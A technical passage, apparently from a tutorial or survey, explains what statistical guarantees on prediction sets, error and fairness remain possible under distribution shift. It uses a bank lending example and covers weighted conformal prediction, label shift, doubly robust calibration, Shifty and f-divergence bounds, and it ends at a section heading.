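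Giving more weight to old files that resemble the new applications can help or hurt, and the available data may not show which. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks for which all the available data look the same, yet weighting greatly improves the model in one task and makes it much worse in the other. Larger samples are only a partial remedy. Ben-David and Urner (2012) show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under covariate shift, with P and Q closely related and a small class that contains a perfect model for Q, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

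*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists many proven upper bounds on error under Q, but most contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. In one well-known bound, this term includes the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve on Q. Without outcomes from Q, the bank can only assume that the term is small.

The bank's own problem is easier, because it already has a model and only wants to calibrate it. If it knew the density ratio, which is how much more likely each application is under Q than under P, it could weight the old files by that ratio and recover a finite-sample guarantee under covariate shift. But it usually has to estimate the ratio. In *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prove that if a method is valid for every unknown covariate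 shift, its prediction set must include almost every possible outcome with probability at least 1 − α. If the outcome can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite.

The proof uses hypothesis testing. Let T be 1 for a recent application and 0 for an old file. Covariate shift means that, among people with the same features X, the outcome Y does not depend on T, so Y and T are conditionally independent given X. Suppose the bank had a method whose sets missed the true outcome at most 10% of the time under every covariate shift. The bank could then test conditional independence by waiting for a recent applicant's outcome and rejecting if the set had missed it. This test would wrongly reject at most 10% of the time.

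Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when X is continuous, any test with this property rejects at most 10% of the time under every distribution, including those where conditional independence fails badly. Suppose every recent borrower loses the bank almost exactly the same amount, y. The set can still miss at most 10% of the time, so it must contain amounts near y. The bank chose the set without seeing any recent losses, so the set would have been the same for any other y. It must therefore contain almost every possible amount at least 90% of the time.

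The theorem of Shah and Peters applies even to large changes in the relation of outcome to input, because no two applicants have exactly the same continuous features. If the bank records debts to many decimal places, the last few digits could in principle determine both when an application arrived and whether it ends in default. Conditional independence would then hold exactly, but a finite sample could look just as it would if the relation had changed. Nobody expects digits to behave this way, but a distribution-free guarantee has to cover this case.

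Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove a similar result for high-probability guarantees. With a limit α on the miss rate and a failure probability δ, the set can leave out almost any given outcome with probability at most α + δ. They note that much the same holds for discrete outcomes, such as the bank's. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, each of the two outcomes can be missing from at most 15% of the sets, so at least 70% of the sets must be {repay, default}. Limiting the average miss rate to 5% would raise that minimum to 90%, the same as with no assumption about the shift. Both groups of researchers therefore turn to asymptotic guarantees.

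These results don't apply if the bank uses only a few coarse features. With two categories of applicant, it can compare old and new outcomes within each category, and Shah and Peters point out that this is an ordinary testing problem. With continuous features, their theorem implies that the bank can't check covariate shift with a distribution-free test, even if it already has the recent outcomes. It needs a further assumption, such as that similar applicants have similar chances of default.

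### When outcomes arrive every day

Some systems receive the correct answer soon after each prediction. Suppose the bank predicts each day's total loss from defaults and learns the actual figure that evening. It might hope to use these figures to keep the chance of a miss below 10% on each day.

Fang (2026) proves in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that bounded prediction sets cannot guarantee coverage if the distribution may change in an unknown way. The bank has to announce the set for a given day before it knows that day's loss. Because the set is bounded, we can choose a number M so large that the set almost certainly lies below it. If everything were the same up to that morning but the day's loss were greater than M, the bank would announce the same set, and the set would almost certainly miss the loss.

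The bank can't lose more than it has lent, so a set that runs from zero to the total amount of its loans is always valid but uninformative. Past outcomes can't guarantee that a narrower set will be valid today, because the data may start to change today. But one bad day has little effect on an average over several months, so Fang aims to limit the average miss rate over time instead of the rate on each day.

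### Which limits need new outcomes

The two worlds differ only in outcomes, so the argument doesn't apply to quantities that don't depend on outcomes. The bank can measure these quantities again on recent applications and use the same proofs, with Q in place of P.

| Limit | What the bank must observe under Q | New outcomes needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | applications, model outputs and costs | no |
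| Gap in approval rates | decisions and group membership | no |
| Error | decisions and outcomes | yes |
| Gaps in equalized odds | decisions, group membership and outcomes | yes |

Running cost is the easiest case. If the bank refers 145 of 1,000 recent applications, the test in the earlier example gives a p-value of 0.062, low enough to prove the $5 limit at δ = 10%. The new guarantee covers only the distribution that produced those 1,000 applications, so the bank has to repeat the test if the mix changes again. The bank also needs outcomes if it wants to include money lost on defaults in the cost.

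Demographic parity, or equal approval rates, likewise depends only on decisions and group membership. An old certificate for it can soon become invalid. In the earlier example, the model approved 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, so it approved 87% of group 1 and 81% of group 2. If repayment in group 2 then falls from 85% to 75% and the model treats repayers and defaulters as it did before, the approval rate in that group falls to 75% and the gap between the groups doubles from 6 to 12 percentage points.

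*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives a general bound on such changes. Each group's approval rate moves by the change in its repayment rate times the difference between the approval rates of repayers and defaulters. Here that is 10 points times 0.6, or 6 points. The difference between repayers and defaulters tends to be larger for a more accurate model, so its approval gap between groups tends to be less stable.

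Equalized odds has the opposite problem. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies shifts in which each group's repayment rate changes, but the mix of applications from its repayers and from its defaulters stays the same. The gaps in equalized odds don't change under such a shift, so an old certificate remains valid. The paper also proves that a useful model can't have equal approval rates both before and after the shift, except in degenerate cases. To make approval rates equal again, the bank would have to adjust its cut-offs, but it could do this and certify the new gap with unlabelled applications.

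Without that assumption, the bank can't learn the gaps in equalized odds from unlabelled applications. Suppose 1,000 people from group 2 apply, of whom 850 would repay, and the model approves 810 and declines 190. If 85 of the people it declines would have repaid, it declines 10% of repayers, the same as in group 1. If all 190 would have repaid, it declines about 22%. The bank sees the same applications and decisions in both cases. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) likewise warns that methods that use only labels from P can fail under Q, especially for definitions of fairness that depend on the true outcome.

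The bank needs outcomes to check the error limit but not the cost limit. It can't solve this problem by referring more applications, because at $5 per application it can refer only about 16% of them. The model decides the other 84%, and without outcomes or assumptions the bank can't rule out that all of those decisions are wrong.

If the bank collects new outcomes and Q then stays the same, the difficulty goes away, because the bank can calibrate on files from Q as it did on files from P. Han and colleagues calculate how many files it needs if coverage must hold separately for each true answer. With 90% coverage and 90% confidence that every threshold is valid, their method needs at least 36 repayers and 36 defaulters to give informative sets. If 10% of applicants default, finding 36 defaulters takes about 360 loans. With 60 possible answers instead of two, the method needs at least 68 cases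 of each answer.

Those are the minimum numbers, and the resulting sets may be much larger than necessary. Han and colleagues prove that estimating every threshold to within ε takes on the order of ε⁻² log K cases per answer, so halving ε takes about four times as many cases. The bank also has to pick the 360 borrowers at random, as it did for its old files.

### How often are real shifts this bad?

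A critic could reply that these theorems are about worst cases. Real recessions don't make the outcome of every loan random, and the last digits of an applicant's debt don't encode that outcome. Models often work tolerably well on new data.

Garg and colleagues use a model's confidence to estimate its error rate on new data. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is then the estimate of the new error rate. In tests on many image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It used only the model's outputs on the new data, so the shifts in those tests must usually have affected the model's confidence. But a theorem in the same paper implies that the method fails on some shifts.

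Doula also found that serious failures were rare. Most of the tests used clear photographs for calibration and similar photographs with blur, noise or altered brightness or contrast for deployment. The method learned from unlabelled pairs of clear and altered images how to convert one kind into the other, then calibrated on converted images. Without further correction, coverage fell short by more than one percentage point in only 11 of 328 configurations. In those 11 it averaged 87.9%, compared with 89.9% for calibration on labelled deployment images. A more cautious version of the method restored coverage in all 11, but its sets were 1.82 times as large.

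This evidence is weaker for the bank than it looks, because the images in each pair shared the same true answer by design. A blurred photograph of a dog, for example, is still a photograph of a dog. The tests therefore excluded the kind of change that the two-worlds argument depends on, whereas a recession can give two identical applications different outcomes because they arrived in different years. Doula acknowledges that a shift that leaves no trace in the unlabelled data is inherently difficult to detect. The 328 configurations also aren't a random sample of the shifts a bank might meet, so 11 in 328 isn't the probability that the bank's next guarantee will fail.

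Good average coverage can also hide very poor coverage for some classes. Han and colleagues found this when they tested models that recognize human actions or classify images. Calibrating each class separately on the old data helped under some shifts and failed under others. They claim only that the problem occurs with common models and realistic shifts, not that every deployment has it.

The critic is right that a bank needn't expect its model to collapse whenever the economy changes, but a good record on past shifts supports only a forecast about the next one, not a guarantee. Hoping for a mild shift doesn't give the bank a more informative guarantee either, because a method that is valid for every shift has to produce near-vacuous prediction sets even when the shift is mild. If the bank has reason to believe that only certain kinds of change are likely, it has to state this as an assumption.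 Han and colleagues stress that their theorem still allows guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a limit on the density ratio, because each of these assumptions excludes some possibilities that the data alone cannot exclude.

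## What can be guaranteed when the kind of shift is known?

Suppose the bank has reason to believe that its applicants have become older but that people with the same features repay as often as before. The bank can still use its old files to estimate how often people with given features repay, but the files include too small a share of older applicants. It can correct the proportions by weighting each file, and in some cases it keeps an exact finite-sample guarantee.

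### Weighting the calibration files

Under covariate shift, the correct weight for a file with features x is its density ratio, w(x). Suppose 20% of the 1,000 old files and 50% of new applications come from people over 60, and nothing has changed within either age group. An older applicant's file then has a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and a younger applicant's 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

Without weights, the coverage of the bank's prediction sets can fall well below its target. Suppose the ordinary threshold for 90% coverage gives sets that omit the true outcome for 40 of the 800 younger applicants (5%) and 60 of the 200 older ones (30%), which is 10% of the applicants in the original data. In the new mix, half the applicants are younger and half are older, so the sets omit the true outcome for 17.5% of them and coverage falls to 82.5%.

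Weighted conformal prediction, the method introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, gives file i the share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new application. The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an imaginary score of infinity, which stands in for the new applicant's unknown score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

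For an older applicant, the weights add up to 1,002.5. Scores above the threshold may make up a tenth of that, or 100.25. The applicant's own imaginary score makes up 2.5, which leaves 97.75 for the files. A threshold that misses 35 older applicants and 16 younger ones uses 97.5 (35 × 2.5 + 16 × 0.625). It misses 17.5% of the older applicants and 2% of the younger ones, which averages 9.75% in the new mix. The threshold for a younger applicant can be slightly lower because her weight is smaller.

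To see why this works, suppose we shuffle the old files and the new case, with its outcome filled in, into one pile. If P and Q were the same, each of the 1,001 cases would be equally likely to be the new one. When they differ, the probability that a given case is the new one is proportional to its weight, so an older applicant's case (weight 2.5) is four times as likely to be the new one as a younger applicant's (weight 0.625). The new score therefore falls at or below a threshold with probability at least 90% if at least 90% of the total weight does. Replacing the unknown score with infinity cannot lower the threshold, so the guarantee still holds.

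Older applicants still have a miss rate of 17.5% in this example, because the guarantee holds only on average over the new mix of applicants. If age were the only thing that had changed, the bank could instead calibrate the two age groups separately, without knowing the new proportions. Weighting is more useful when the ratio depends on many features at once and there are too few files to calibrate each combination separately.

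### How a few large weights use up the data

Weighted files give less precise thresholds than the same number of unweighted ones. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size,

n̂ = (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²).

If all the weights are equal, n̂ is n. In the example above, it is 1,000²/1,562.5, or 640. If a kind of applicant that made up 1% of the old files makes up half of the new applications, ten of the 1,000 files have a weight of 50 each, the other 990 have weights of about 0.5, and n̂ is about 40. The standard deviation of coverage between calibration samples is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 equally weighted files and nearly 5 points with 40.

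*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* tests the formula on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a simulated shift in two of the five inputs. Over 5,000 random splits, coverage averaged 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights, against a target of 90%. Coverage varied more from split to split with the weights than without them. It varied almost exactly as much with the weights as it did for ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, calibrated on only n̂ points.

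A large weight on the new application causes a separate problem. If its share of the total weight exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer. For 1,000 files whose weights add up to 1,000 and an α of 10%, this happens to any applicant whose weight is above about 111. The guarantee still holds, but the bank learns nothing about the applicant from the set, because it has seen too few similar people. Yang and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on the same wing data, with their own simulated shift and estimated weights, and got infinitely wide intervals more than 90% of the time. On synthetic data, they got them more than half the time.

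Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of applicants who never appeared in the old files, because their density ratio is infinite. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that any group of inputs with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q.

### When the frequencies of outcomes change

Under label shift, the weight depends on the outcome instead of the features. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 old applicants defaulted, and the default rate then rose from 20% to 60%. A defaulter's file gets a weight of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and a repayer's gets 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The effective sample size is 500. The bank doesn't know the new applicant's outcome, so it tries each possible answer. It checks "default" against a threshold that assumes her weight is 3, and "repay" against one that assumes it is 0.5. Podkopaev and Ramdas studied this form of conformal prediction in 2021, assuming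 known weights, as Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*.

As in that example, the bank can estimate the new default rate from the share of applications that its model declines, but the calculation magnifies any error in that share. The model declines 50% of defaulters and 12.5% of repayers, a difference of 37.5 points, so each percentage point of error in the observed share changes the estimated default rate by 1/0.375, or about 2.7 points. With 1,000 recent applications, the standard error of the estimated default rate is about 4 points, even if the 50% and 12.5% are exactly right. If the model declined defaulters and repayers at nearly the same rate, the estimate would be useless.

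If the bank has enough defaulters in its old files, it can avoid weights by calibrating a separate threshold for each outcome. Label shift doesn't change the distribution of scores among defaulters or among repayers, so sets that contain the true answer for 90% of each group will do so at any default rate, though they may be larger than weighted sets.

### When the ratio is known

The finite-sample guarantee for weighted conformal prediction requires the true density ratio, but only up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels when the weights are normalised. An organisation may know the ratio if it caused the shift. For example, a bank that deliberately labelled twice as many files from one region as from another knows how to reweight the files to correct for that choice.

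Sometimes a summary of the new population is enough to calculate the weights. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* describes a hospital that has labelled records and wants to help a second hospital, which keeps one sensitive fact about each patient private. Suppose that fact is the patient's sex, and patients of the same sex have the same mix of other features at both hospitals. The second hospital then only has to report the percentage of its patients who are women. If women are 40% of patients at the first hospital and 60% at the second, a woman's record gets a weight of 1.5 and a man's gets 0.67, however many other features the records contain.

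The new distribution must also not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard covariate shift treats Q as fixed in advance. If the bank studied its 1,000 files, found that nurses rarely default and then advertised to nurses, Q would depend on which files were in the sample. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift. Conformal prediction can still give a guarantee, but the weights have to account for how the data influenced Q.

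### When the ratio has to be estimated

The bank usually has to estimate the ratio from only a sample of new applications. It can do this by training a classifier to tell new applications from old ones. If the classifier gives an application a probability p̂ of being new, p̂/(1 − p̂) estimates the density ratio up to a constant.

Estimated weights performed well in the test on wing sections, with average coverage of 91.0% whether the classifier was logistic regression or random forests. But the test favoured logistic regression, because the simulated shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so the experimenters limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

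No useful method is valid for every unknown covariate shift, so an estimated ratio can give only an approximate guarantee or one that needs a further assumption. Yang and colleagues reduce the error by also estimating m(θ, x), the probability that an applicant with features x has a conformal score of at most θ. Covariate shift does not change m, so the bank can learn it from the old files.

The bank can then estimate the coverage of a threshold θ under Q in two ways. It can count the old files with scores up to θ, weighted by the estimated ratio, or average its estimate of m over the new applications. Doubly robust calibration combines the two by starting with the average over new applications and adding a correction from the old files, which is the weighted average difference between what happened and what the bank's estimate of m predicted. The bank picks the lowest θ for which the corrected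 estimate reaches 1 − α.

Consider how much older applicants contribute to this estimate. They are 20% of the old files and 50% of new applications, and suppose 70% of them truly have scores up to θ. Their true contribution to coverage is 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.35. Suppose the bank wrongly estimates the 70% as 80% and the weight as 2.2 instead of 2.5. (With only two age groups it could count people and get the weight right, but a ratio estimated from many features could easily be this far off.)

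- Weighting alone gives 0.2 × 2.2 × 0.70 = 0.308, an error of 0.042.
- The estimate of m alone gives 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.400, an error of 0.050.
- The combination gives 0.400 + 0.2 × 2.2 × (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.356, an error of 0.006.

The last error is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, the product of the mistakes in the two estimates and the group's share of the old files. If either estimate were exactly right, this error would be zero, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust.

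Yang and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus two terms. The first is the product of the typical errors in the two estimates, divided by the share of new applications in the combined data. If both typical errors are 0.1 and half the data are new applications, this term is 2 percentage points. The second shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bank can't calculate a guaranteed coverage level from this bound, because it doesn't know its own estimation errors and the theorem leaves a constant in the second term unspecified. In simulations, the method reached its coverage target with finite intervals, whereas weighted conformal prediction exceeded the 90% target by more than 7 percentage points, largely because many of its intervals were infinite.

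### A high-probability guarantee under covariate shift

Park and colleagues give a high-probability guarantee by turning the old files into a sample from Q. They assume the bank knows the true weights and an upper bound b on them. The bank keeps each file with probability w(x)/b. In the example with older applicants, b is 2.5, so the bank keeps all 200 older applicants and about a quarter of the 800 younger ones. The roughly 400 files that remain are independent draws from the new mix, so the bank can apply the exact binomial limit to them.

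The method keeps n/b files on average, so it soon has too few as the largest weight, b, grows. If a group goes from 1% to 50% of cases, b is 50 and the bank keeps about 20 of its 1,000 files. Proving a 10% limit with δ at 10% takes at least 22 files, even with no misses among them.

If the bank has to estimate the weights, it needs an interval for each file's weight, and all the intervals must contain the true weights with high probability. It then assumes the worst case, using the top of the interval where a prediction set misses the truth and the bottom where the set is correct. The chance that any interval misses its true weight adds to δ. To get these intervals, Park and colleagues divide the inputs into ten bins and count how many old and new cases fall in each. This requires the two distributions to be smooth within each bin. Park and colleagues choose the parameter that sets how smooth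 they are assumed to be, and leave a rigorous way to estimate it to future work. The bank's finite-sample guarantee would therefore depend on an unverified smoothness assumption.

Park and colleagues tested their method with a 10% limit on misses, on eight shifts between collections of images and one case in which the mix stayed the same. It stayed within the limit in all nine, though its sets were sometimes very large. When the deployment images were all infographics, ordinary calibration missed the true label 36.3% of the time. Weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights missed it 11.4% of the time, so errors in the weights were enough to push it over even a limit on the average miss rate. Park and colleagues' method missed it 7.8% of the time, but its average set contained 216 of the 345 possible labels. Small sets weren't possible because the underlying model was wrong about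 71% of these images.

### Shifty: fairness limits when group proportions change

A bank may know how the make-up of its applicants will change but have no new applications yet. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, a family of algorithms for this case. Shifty extends the Seldonian approach, in which an algorithm trains a candidate model on half of the data and returns the model only if it passes a fairness test on the other half.

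Shifty distinguishes the groups that the bank wants to treat fairly from the groups whose proportions change. For example, the bank may want to limit unfairness to women while the age mix shifts. The demographic shift assumption is then that the proportions of the age groups change, but the joint distribution of features, outcome and sex within each age group stays the same. The second part matters most for the proof, but the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) leaves it out, defining demographic shift only as a change in the distribution of a sensitive attribute.

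This assumption can hold when the ordinary covariate shift assumption fails. For example, a model might use income and debt but not age, while older people repay more often than younger people with the same income and debt. If the share of older applicants grows, the repayment rate at a given income and debt rises, so the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome changes. Shifty can still work because it reweights by age, even if the model doesn't use age.

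Suppose the bank wants to decline at most 20% of women who would repay. Let H be 1 if the model declines a person and 0 otherwise, and let ξ be the condition that the person is a woman who would repay. Each file that meets the condition gets a weight that depends on its age group t:

φ(t) = Pr_Q(T = t | ξ) / Pr_P(T = t | ξ).

The bank computes the top of this fraction from the new age proportions and the share of each age group that meets the condition. Suppose women who would repay make up 40% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones. If older people rise from 20% to 50% of all applicants, their share of these women rises from 25% to about 57%. The weights for these women are therefore about 2.29 for the older group and 0.57 for the younger, compared with 2.5 and 0.625 for all applicants.

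If the model declines 28% of the older women who would repay and 12% of the younger ones, the overall rate rises from 16% to about 21%. A test on the old mix could approve the model, although it will break the limit after the shift. Giguere and colleagues prove that the average of φ(T)·H over the old files that meet the condition is an unbiased estimate of the new rate. The version of Shifty that they tested adds a margin based on Student's t-test,

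upper limit = average of φH + t × s/√N,

where N is the number of files that meet the condition, s is the standard deviation of the weighted values, and t is the multiplier for confidence 1 − δ. The model passes the test only if this limit is at most 20%.

The bank may know only that older people will make up between 20% and 50% of applicants. Shifty then uses the highest upper limit for any mix in that range. If the true mix is in the range, its limit can't exceed the highest one, so the guarantee still holds. Shifty searches for the highest limit with a numerical optimizer, and the proof assumes that the optimizer finds it. For a gap between two groups, Shifty bounds each group's rate and combines the bounds.

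### How Shifty performed

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on two datasets, with five definitions of fairness and δ set to 5%. The first dataset has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, of which they used only those of Black and white people. The task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 while limiting unfairness between races as the proportions of the sexes changed. In the test with known proportions, one sex fell from 32.4% to 15.0% of cases. In the test with intervals, they gave Shifty only a range for that sex's share, from 16.2% to 66.1%.

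The second test used the Brazilian student records and grade prediction task from Thomas and colleagues. It set fairness limits between men and women while the racial mix of students changed. One racial group rose from 0.6% to 30% of students, and the largest fell from 87.1% to 60%. Weights based on these shares would be about 50 for each student in the first group, and the effective sample size would be about 6% of the actual one.

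When the proportions were known, Shifty returned an unfair model in at most 5% of trials for every definition of fairness on both datasets. Three existing methods (Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn) often exceeded that rate, although Fairlearn consistently met one of the census limits. On the census data, Shifty was about as accurate as the best of the other methods. On the student data, it usually returned "no solution found" under the three strictest limits, which all the other methods broke in more than 5% of trials.

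These experiments test the algorithm but not its assumption, because Giguere and colleagues created each shift by resampling a fixed population in new proportions, so everything within a group stayed the same by design.

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the Shifty experiments with the original code. They found support for the fairness guarantee but couldn't confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy. They point out that Shifty and the methods it was compared with used different classifiers and optimizers, which makes accuracy hard to compare.

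Like the Seldonian regressions that Thomas and colleagues tested, this version of Shifty has only an approximate guarantee, because the t-test assumes that the values follow a bell curve. Decisions to decline are recorded as 0 or 1, which doesn't fit that assumption, and a weight of 50 makes the values more uneven. Suppose a sample of 1,000 files contains six people from a group that will grow to 30% of applicants, and the model declines 30% of that group. The chance that it declines none of the six is about 12%. The test would then estimate the group's decline rate as zero, and its limit could easily be too low.

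Giguere and colleagues advise users with very few observations to choose an interval that doesn't rely on this approximation. Hoeffding's inequality would be valid, but with 1,000 values between 0 and 50 its margin is about 1.9, which is useless for a rate that can't exceed 1. It may be better to bound each group's rate separately and then combine the bounds using the new proportions. For a group with six files and no declines, the exact upper limit at 95% confidence is 39%. That limit is high, but if the group makes up 30% of applicants, it adds at most 12 percentage points to the overall rate.

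### How often do these assumptions hold?

The assumption of covariate shift seems to fail often in data about people. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in tabular data and found that the relation between input and outcome often changed. Weighting can't correct such a change. If people with the same job and education earn more in one state than in another, a bank can reweight its records from the first state to match the second state's mix of jobs and education, but the records will still reflect the first state's pay.

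Corrections for fairness can fail in the same way. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a correction that worked in the environment where researchers developed it but slightly worsened fairness in another. The summary concludes that a model can be both fair and robust to a new environment only under strong assumptions about the shift.

The bank should therefore ask what caused its shift. If a branch closed and its customers now apply elsewhere, only the proportions may have changed. An advertising campaign aimed at retired people changes the age mix, but the retired people who respond may need money more urgently than those who applied before, in which case older applicants would no longer repay at the old rate. A recession directly changes how often people with the same features repay, which neither covariate shift nor demographic shift allows for.

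A few labelled cases from the new distribution allow weaker assumptions. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) uses a sample from each distribution to extend the weighting approach to shifts in which the relationship between input and outcome also changes.

Even where weighting fails, the visible part of a shift can indicate how large the rest is. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examined large projects in which many research sites repeated the same experiments. Reweighting the participants at one site to resemble those at another often didn't explain the difference between their results. But on a standardized scale, the unexplained part of the shift was often no larger than the visible change in the participants. This is an empirical pattern in one kind of study, so a bank couldn't use it as a proof, but it could help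 the bank judge how large a change in repayment behaviour to allow for.

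## What can be guaranteed when only the size of the shift is limited?

Reweighting the old files can't restore the guarantee in a recession. But if the bank is willing to assume a numerical limit on the size of the change, it can keep using the old files, provided it aims for a lower error rate than the one it has to meet. The limit applies to applications and outcomes together, so the mix of applicants and their repayment behaviour may both change.

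### Two simple margins

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. If the distance is 2%, the old population can be turned into the new one by replacing 2% of its cases with others, which may be of any kind.

A missed answer is an event, so if the distance between P and Q is at most ε, the miss rate under Q is at most ε higher than under P. A bank that calibrates its prediction sets to a miss rate of α − ε under P therefore has a miss rate of at most α under Q. The same bound holds for the average of any loss between 0 and 1.

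With a 5% limit on errors and ε at 2%, the bank has to aim for 3%, and conformal risk control allows 29 errors on 1,000 files instead of 49. Of the four settings the bank tried earlier, only D, with 27 errors, meets this limit. It refers 16% of applications and costs $4.90 per application, just below the $5 budget. With ε at 3%, the bank could allow only 19 errors, and none of the four settings would qualify. Once ε reaches α, only a system that never makes an error would meet the limit, because the replaced cases could all be ones that the model gets wrong.

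The bank could instead assume that no case is more than Γ times as likely under Q as under P. The probability of a miss is the sum of the probabilities of the cases where the set misses. Each of these is at most Γ times larger under Q, so the miss rate is too, and the bank can keep it to at most α by calibrating at α/Γ. For α = 10% and Γ = 5, the bank calibrates at 2%. It then needs at least 49 files to get an informative prediction set, compared with nine at 10%.

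### Limits on other distances

Both margins follow from the worst shift that the assumption allows. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, solve the same problem for a large family of distances called f-divergences. Each has the form

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)],

where w is the density ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If P and Q are the same, w is always 1 and the divergence is zero.

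Their main observation is that the bank only has to compare two coins. A prediction set either contains the true answer or doesn't, and reducing each case to this yes-or-no fact can't increase the divergence. Let β be the coverage under P and z the coverage under Q. If the divergence is at most ρ, the worst possible z is the smallest one for which

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

The bank finds the β for which this worst case equals 1 − α and calibrates at that stricter level. The level depends on f, ρ and α but not on the data, so the bank can use the ordinary conformal procedure with a different target. For total variation, this gives the margin α − ε, as *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes.

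With f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, the formula becomes a limit on the standard deviation s of the density ratio. A miss rate of m under P can rise to at most m + s√(m(1 − m)) under Q. The table applies the three limits to two shifts for a bank that wants to miss at most 10% of true outcomes. In the first shift, the share of applicants over 60 rises from 20% to 50%, as in the earlier example. In the second shift, 1% of new applications are of a kind never seen before. Each cell gives the size of the shift and the miss rate the bank must aim for on its old files.

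| What the bank limits | More older applicants | A new kind of applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 30%: no useful target | 1%: aim for 9% |
| Standard deviation of the density ratio | 0.75: aim for 1.35% | infinite: no useful target |
| Largest density ratio | 2.5: aim for 4% | infinite: no useful target |

The bank therefore has to consider what kind of change it expects, even when it limits only the size. Knowing more about the shift also lets it allow more misses. With a largest ratio of 2.5, the bank can allow 39 misses on 1,000 files, compared with 51 for an older applicant when it knew the exact weights.

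The guarantee of Cauchois and colleagues holds in finite samples, apart from a shortfall of order 1/n. For a standard deviation of 0.75 and 1,000 files, the shortfall is about 0.4 percentage points, and a slightly stricter target removes it.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises this approach for treating the whole shift as one unknown. Suppose the bank knows how the age mix has changed and fears only that any outcome could become up to 1.25 times as likely for people with the same features. If it covers both changes with a single limit, Γ is 2.5 × 1.25, or about 3.1, and it must aim for a miss rate of 3.2% on the old mix. It could instead weight the files by age and apply the limit of 1.25 only to the change in outcomes. It would then aim for 10%/1.25, or 8%, on the new mix. This target is less strict, because in the earlier example a miss rate of 9.75% on the new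 mix corresponded to 5.1% on the old one.

### Data that drift over time

A single limit on the shift treats all the old files alike, although last month's files probably resemble today's applications more than files from three years ago do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the bank give each file a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The new case has weight 1, and the threshold is computed as in weighted conformal prediction. They prove that coverage is at least

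1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of cases and its distribution after file i and the new case are swapped. If every dᵢ were zero, the rank argument behind conformal prediction would apply with weights in place of counts. Each swap changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ, and the bound averages these changes. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of file i and the new case.

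Suppose the distribution drifts by 0.01 percentage points from each file to the next. With 1,000 equally weighted files, the bound allows coverage to fall by 10 points, so a 90% target guarantees only 80% coverage. If each file instead gets 99% of the weight of the one after it, coverage falls by at most about 2 points, but the weighted files give only as much precision as about 200 equally weighted ones. In this example, the bank could do just as well by keeping only the newest 200 files.

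Unlike density ratios, these weights have to be fixed before the bank sees the data, and they can protect against a drift whose form the bank doesn't know. If the cases are exchangeable, the distances are zero and the weights don't reduce coverage. The bound also holds if we measure the distances on the conformal scores alone, so drift in features the model doesn't use doesn't weaken it. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of the weighted version stayed close to the target. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the bound to control losses other than missed answers.

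The bank can't calculate its guaranteed coverage without knowing the distances. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum of these distances is small.

### Distances that account for how far scores move

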